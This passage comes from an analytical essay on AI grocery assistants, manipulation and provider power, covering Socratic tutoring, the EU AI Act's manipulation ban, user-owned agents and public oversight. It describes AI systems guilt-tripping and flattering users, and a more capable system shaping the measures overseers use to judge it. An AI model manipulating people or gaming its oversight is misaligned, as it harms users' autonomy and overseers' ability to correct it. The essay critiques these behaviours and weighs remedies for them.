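If the problem with nudges is that they bypass people's reasoning, an assistant might do better to prompt that reasoning. Koralus proposes AI agents that behave like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure the student has faced the main questions and isn't just repeating something. She doesn't try to win the student over to a particular view, and she accepts that the student's answers may differ from hers.

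Koralus's standard for success is "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering an appropriate range of questions. Koralus gives the example of a man in a hurry who is about to order fish and vegetables from a delivery service. If he stopped to think about his health and the delivery time, he would order the same thing. Then the screen shows him what is most popular nearby, and he switches because he is afraid of missing out. He would lose that fear if he reflected on it, so the nudge has pushed him out of equilibrium, although it gave him true information and removed no options.

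The proposal answers the charge of manipulation well. A tutor of this kind chooses her questions to bring out the student's reasons, which Klenk's manipulator doesn't care about doing. The proposal also partly addresses McCord's worry, since the user keeps practising. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, but have not tested, something similar for flattering chatbots, which could ask questions that help people think a quarrel through before taking a side.

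But questions can also steer people. An assistant that always asks about sugar and never about pleasure will shift most shoppers' choices in the same direction. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that emotional manipulation can take the form of a question. He therefore requires the system itself to aim at the truth, but users will find it very hard to check whether it does. Among the early signs that this goal is realistic, he cites an experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite the same experiment as evidence of how persuasive chatbots are. The difficulty is that both readings may be right.

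An assistant that questioned every item in a basket would also be unbearable. Koralus requires only that people be responsive to questions when they arise. Someone at a good dinner doesn't have to consider whether there is a better one elsewhere, and someone with a well-stocked fridge can eat what she finds there without questioning the choice. For most groceries, then, even a philosophical assistant will need defaults, and the user will need some way of knowing that she would endorse them.

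Reasoning with the user does not by itself limit the provider's power. A company could run an excellent tutor for three years and then replace it overnight with a system designed to sell. Koralus also asks for strict privacy, for users to own and configure their systems, for protection against unauthorised changes and interruptions of service, and for a market in which agents compete. He adds these conditions, which have little to do with Socratic dialogue, because a system that only reasons with people could still leave them dependent on whoever runs it.

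### The European ban and a right not to be manipulated

*Article 5* of the AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Paragraph 1(a) prohibits a practice when all of the following are true:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
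- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

*The AI Act explained*, by the law firm Holla, makes clear that the ban covers only practices that meet all of the conditions. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the provision, speaks of deceiving people by "nudging them into decisions in a way that subverts and impairs their autonomy". It says significant harm includes sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

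The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, treat the technique and the distortion of behaviour as separate components of the ban. They also discuss personalised advertising, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They are meant to help authorities apply the prohibitions consistently, but Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that they are not binding.

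An assistant that told the coeliac user a loaf was gluten-free, to help a shop clear its stock, could well fall under the ban, because it would have deceived her into a purchase likely to make her ill. The guilt trip over the crisps almost certainly would not, because putting crisps back does nobody significant harm. The lie about the sweetened yoghurt falls outside the ban for the same reason, and the chatbot that sold sponsored novels probably does too.

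According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act's ban on manipulative AI is meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The harm condition fits that goal poorly. It makes sense to a welfarist, but a Kantian would say that the law overlooks the wrong whenever the victim is unharmed. Legislators still had a practical reason for a threshold, since banning all manipulative influence would require them to settle disputes about pension defaults that philosophers have not settled.

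The wording also treats intention inconsistently. A distortion counts even if it is only an effect, which helps where nobody planned it. But the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and that word fits poorly with a guilt trip that training happened to favour and no one at the company had noticed.

Sunstein wants the law to do more about manipulation in general. In an October 2025 interview, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler), he discussed the argument for a right not to be manipulated, and he thinks Choice Engines in particular need legal safeguards. Such a right could reach further than the European ban if it did not depend on significant harm. But his own definition would make it hard to apply, because if manipulation comes in degrees, as he says, and is sometimes justified, a court would have to decide how much is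 too much. The survival figure would be a hard case.

A republican has good reason to welcome either law, because a provider that faces punishment for deceiving its users has less power over them than one that has only a policy against it. The provider can withdraw a voluntary opt-out, a helpful notice or a Socratic assistant when it likes, but not a ban.

Even so, the ban covers only a small part of the power. It deals mainly with misrepresentation, one of Pettit's four ways of interfering with a choice, and only above the threshold of harm. The coeliac user's provider could comply fully and still drop her shop or charge her for her own record, as long as it was honest about doing so.

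## Remedies that change who holds the power: user control, exit and public oversight

Stopping a provider from openly using its power against its users requires someone else to take over part of that power. Users could take it themselves, threaten to move to a rival, or rely on a public authority.

### Nudges the user sets herself

The smallest change that gives users more power is a setting they control. For example, a user can tell her assistant to put fruit above biscuits, and cancel the instruction whenever she likes.

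A setting guards better against manipulation when it specifies a method rather than only a goal. A user who chooses "Put fruit first" knows what will happen and why. Because "Whatever works" specifies only the goal, it left one user open to a reminder of her father's death, even though she could have revoked it as easily as "Put fruit first."

A setting also gives the user less power than it seems to. She decides whether fruit comes first, but the provider decides whether she still has that choice next month and whether a strawberry yoghurt counts as fruit. The helper with the small plates has no comparable power over the diner.

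How quickly the user can regain control also matters. The partner who keeps the key to the sweet cupboard returns it at 24 hours' notice, and the arrangement is useful only because of that delay. An assistant that restored the crisps as soon as its user wanted them would be little help, but one that refused for a month would be overruling her. She can avoid both problems by choosing the delay in advance, as long as the provider cannot lengthen it.

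### An adviser sealed off from everyone but its user

The personal adviser Lang proposes would give its user control over much more than a few settings. It would start as an ordinary language model. Once paired with a user, it would build one model of her as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and revise both as she changes. From then on, only she could supply it with information, through what Lang calls a "single intake valve."

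This would stop a seller from paying to have its products recommended. But it suits an assistant that gives advice better than one that does the shopping, because a shopping assistant has to read prices and stock lists written by shops.

Lang leaves open how anyone would verify such a design. A technically able user could run the adviser on her own computer and confirm that it received no other input. But that would not reveal what its developer had trained into it. For that, she would need outside experts to test the model, or a developer willing to disclose its training records.

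Someone also has to choose the adviser's logic for spotting contradictions, its standard of evidence, and its theory of how people's values change. Lang admits that these assumptions come from outside the user, and that a third party could influence her indirectly by choosing them. His theory of how values change draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who thinks people can aspire to values they do not yet fully grasp. If an aspiring vegetarian craves a steak, Lang's adviser would favor her vegetarianism by default, though she could challenge this. An adviser built on another theory might give her appetite more weight.

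Lang argues that letting each user pick the theory would not work, because an adviser that used one theory to approve a switch to another would have abandoned the standard that justified the switch. He suggests telling users about the theory instead, perhaps by advertising the product as "Callardian" and explaining what that means. This is reasonable if the adviser's assumptions stay fixed. Someone who buys a book of Stoic advice knows its outlook, and the publisher cannot rewrite her copy. But if the developer can update the adviser's assumptions after the sale, the user depends on the developer again.

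She may also end up arguing with the adviser about who she is. If she suddenly says she no longer cares about animals, it asks for her reasons and may not change its record of her values until she gives some. Lang stresses that the adviser never vetoes her actions, but she still wouldn't fully control the record behind its advice. A republican would want her to be able to overwrite that record in the end, even if this made the advice worse.

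None of this determines how the adviser influences her. Even with every advertiser shut out, it may still be able to identify exactly which memory will make her put the steak back. Lang acknowledges that it could give only plainly worded facts or could be "highly manipulative", for example by exploiting her biases. He would make restraint the default and let users choose otherwise, but he concedes that the behaviour of a heavily personalised system is hard to predict, which makes informed consent difficult.

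### Leaving, and owning the assistant

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, propose a more ambitious way to give users control. A platform agent acts for a company that stands between its users and the businesses they deal with. An agent advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Their case for advocates is partly republican. They argue that when two parties depend on dealing with each other and can do so only through a self-interested go-between, they are subject to its arbitrary power, and that they would escape this power if each had a loyal representative.

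Kapoor and colleagues expect a general assistant to be harder to leave than a website, because it will have learned about its user over several years. They want governments to explore applying data-portability rules to agents from the outset. A readable file of safe foods would make the coeliac user much less dependent on her assistant. It would be harder to transfer what the assistant has learned but never written down, such as how much extra she will pay for a loaf that doesn't crumble.

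A provider's power over users is more serious when they have fewer alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an assistant whose built-in values stop it from buying meat. If its user can easily switch assistants or go to the shop, they think nobody has coerced her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, she may have a real complaint of coercion against the people who chose its values.

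Exit is less effective against manipulation. Schmidt considers the objection that consumers already control private nudges by taking their business elsewhere. He replies that companies learn very little about what they did wrong from losing a customer, and that falling sales may prompt them to try more tricks. Effective nudges also bring in sales, so the market tends to reward them.

De Freitas and colleagues found that when a companion app replied manipulatively to a goodbye, people became more inclined to stop using it. Competition may therefore discourage pressure that users resent, but it is much less likely to discourage flattery, which users often like.

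Owning the assistant doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose the user who gave in over the crisps downloads an open model, one whose files anyone can copy and use, and runs it with no connection to its developer. The model learned to use guilt trips during training because they worked, so it still tells her that it hurts to see her spoil the shopping. No company can now change the assistant, charge her for it or read her lists, but if software can manipulate anyone, the assistant manipulates her as much as before. Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty to its user is "far from solved".

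She would also still depend on other people. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few users will build their own agents, so she would probably rely on a small company, which might later change its business model. That company might use a model from Meta or Google, and Kapoor and colleagues expect these firms' licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. A shop could also block her assistant. They therefore want public investment in models and computing power, and competition authorities that stop platforms from shutting out independent agents, which would make her independence from the provider depend partly on the state.

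### Containing private nudges with public ones

Schmidt argues that people who worry about domination should usually want more nudging by democratic governments, because it can limit companies' power to nudge. He draws on *Phishing for Phools*, in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that markets systematically reward companies for tricking their customers. Health clubs, for example, lock people into contracts by exploiting their optimism about how often they will exercise. Large internet companies set lax privacy defaults to collect personal data.

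Schmidt describes four ways to contain such nudges. The last column of the table applies each to the grocery assistant.

| Method | Schmidt's example | Possible use with a grocery assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the private nudge | Health warnings in place of cigarette branding | A public dietary ranking in place of the provider's |
| Regulate it | Stricter default privacy settings | A rule that commissions must not affect preselection |
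| Counteract it | Traffic-light labels on unhealthy food in wholesome packaging | A public nutrition label beside each preselected item |
| Threaten to regulate it | Oversight that prompts a company to drop a bad nudge | An inspector with power to order changes to the rule |

Schmidt gives two reasons for bringing private nudging under public control. Companies answer mainly to their shareholders, so public control would probably leave consumers better off. It would also replace a power that people don't control with one they do, which matters to a republican even where the private nudge was harmless. Schmidt doesn't want to abolish private nudges, some of which are helpful. He also accepts that regulation has costs and that nudging can require excessive data collection.

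The second reason holds only if people really control the public nudger. A government could also hand nudging over to a body that the public controls less. Schmidt himself raises this question about the part-privatisation of Britain's Behavioural Insights unit.

Containment protects against manipulation only in some cases. A traffic-light label gives the shopper a relevant fact in a form she can use quickly. A photograph of a diseased lung may do the same for a smoker, or may only frighten him. A public default may work through inertia, just as the company's default did. Schmidt expects democratic norms and an alert public to filter out nudges with illicit aims, but someone can manipulate people even for an aim that everybody shares.

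### Queloz's three constraints

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz proposes three political constraints on personal advisers. Preventing domination should take priority, the public should be able to contest the norms advisers work by, and designers should recognise that some civic burdens are not personal ones. The proposal belongs to what the political theorist Judith Shklar called the liberalism of fear, which gives more weight to preventing the worst evils than to achieving the greatest good.

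The first constraint would sometimes make an adviser less useful. Even if an adviser could help the coeliac user slightly more by keeping her record in a form that only its provider can read, it should use a portable form. Lang agrees that preventing domination comes before helping people live up to their aspirations. He also supports public contestation, with some reservations about how far democratic control should go.

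But this priority alone wouldn't protect the woman with the guilt-tripping model in her kitchen, because nobody dominates her through it. Contestable norms might help if the public could object to guilt trips and developers had to respond before releasing the next model.

Lang rejects the third constraint. Queloz worries that personal advisers will treat injustices as problems for users to solve through self-improvement. A household that lives miles from affordable fresh food, for example, might receive tips on budgeting and willpower. Lang replies that an adviser that artificially pushed a political outlook on its user would no longer be personalised. He is right that this would impose a view on her, and doing it without telling her might well be manipulation.

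An adviser could still tell her that thousands of nearby households have the same difficulty, and leave her to draw her own conclusions. That fact is relevant to what she should do, but Lang's adviser, which gets its information only from her, could not learn it unless she already knew.

### The outvoted user

Collective control gives each person only a small say. Suppose a majority votes that grocery assistants must not buy meat. If every household shops through an assistant, the rule also restricts what every household eats. A user who voted against it had as much influence as everyone else, so by Pettit's tough-luck test she may have no complaint of domination. But Hamilton points out that a democratic community's moral standards may violate some members' republican liberty.

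Steingrüber and Baum raise two problems with justifying such rules democratically. First, people disagree so deeply about values that they may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which would be too little to regulate an assistant effectively. Anything stronger would again impose some people's values on others. Second, the voting procedure also needs a justification, which some of the people it binds may reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against monopolies and against assistants that all have the same values.

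These objections are strong against letting a majority decide what each household eats, but much weaker against public rules about what a provider may do to its customers. A law that requires portable records gives each user more control over her own assistant without imposing a diet on anyone. So public control seems best suited to limiting the provider, and individual control to choosing the food.

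Even then, the coeliac user needs more than a vote, because most voters can eat ordinary bread. If a public dietary ranking put wholemeal wheat loaves first, she would need an official who could hear her objection and change the rule for people like her.

### Rules that put humans in charge

Some AI developers have themselves promised to keep their systems under human control. According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has set up a team to build a "humanist" superintelligence that remains subordinate and controllable. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that he promised not to continue developing any system that might "run away from us".

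Suppose a developer wrote promises like these into a code of conduct for its models. The code might put human control ahead of a model's capability and autonomy, and require the model to let people shut it down and to abandon any task it couldn't finish within the rules.

"Human control" could mean control by the user, the provider or the public. A user benefits from being able to stop a model herself. The provider's power to stop it leaves the coeliac user as dependent as before, because losing the assistant is one of the things she has to fear. Ranking human control above a model's autonomy doesn't settle whose instruction should prevail when the user and the provider disagree. Kapoor and colleagues warn that companies can use alignment techniques, which keep a model within set limits, to restrict what users do.

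Such rules are useful against an assistant that pursues aims of its own, which is the danger Sparrow had in mind. They do less to prevent manipulation by people, because a perfectly obedient assistant will flatter its user into buying olive oil if the company tells it to. A developer would have to forbid manipulation separately. The developer can also rewrite its code at any time unless a law or contract binds it to that code.

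### Overseers who cannot follow what they oversee

People with formal authority over a system may still be unable to exercise that authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026) divides accountability into overseers' ability to see what an institution does, demand reasons for it, and impose penalties. With a central bank, these three checks can work separately. Legislators who find its reasoning hard to follow can still question its leaders and eventually have them replaced. When an institution is far more capable than its overseers, all three checks weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the institution's performance for themselves.

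The argument concerns a superintelligent system with a role in government, but it extends to any AI whose abilities outgrow the tools for understanding it. Secrecy is an easier problem to solve. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a simple statistical model, but its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits. A law could require disclosure in such a case, but disclosure would achieve little if no one could understand the system's reasoning.

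The grocery provider's preselection rule is probably more like COMPAS, and a competent inspector could understand it once the company disclosed it. The inspector would find it harder to work out why a large model produced a particular appeal on a given day.

Overseers could judge such a system by its results, as people can compare surgeons by their patients' survival rates without knowing how to operate. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that a far more capable system could shape the measures used to judge it. Manipulation is an obvious way to do this. If a regulator relies on satisfaction surveys, an assistant that flatters its users will score well. Controlling a system's power therefore sometimes requires preventing manipulation.

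### Where the remedies conflict

A provider that wants to stop its assistant from manipulating people could have another model read every conversation. That model might have caught the reminder about the user's father before she saw it. But the monitoring would also give the provider a continuous record of what each user fears, regrets and gives in to. The assistant might manipulate her less, while the provider became better able to manipulate her whenever it chose. Kapoor and colleagues note that the more of people's online lives an agent handles, the more its owner can monitor them and block conduct it disapproves of.

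Regulators could check less intrusively by sending simulated shoppers to grocery assistants, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, instead of reading people's private conversations. Simulated shoppers would miss tricks that depend on years of interaction with one person. A monitor on the user's own device that reported only to her might catch some of those, though somebody would have to supply and update it.

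User-owned assistants make manipulation harder for outsiders to find and correct. Nobody could repeat the analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations on assistants whose records never leave people's homes. A company also couldn't withdraw a bad version from every user within a day or so, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. An owner who never installs a correction keeps her independence, but her assistant also keeps using guilt to influence her. She could let a consumer group send her updates that she is free to refuse. Most owners would probably accept them without looking, which would give the group a little of the power that owners had taken from the provider.

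Independent assistants also need protection from one another. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials for agents, and clearinghouses that would handle their transactions, prevent them from manipulating each other and offer redress. They don't think clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would have a single, limited function. But if shops dealt only with approved assistants, the body that approves assistants could cut a household off from its groceries by refusing approval, so the household would need a way to appeal.
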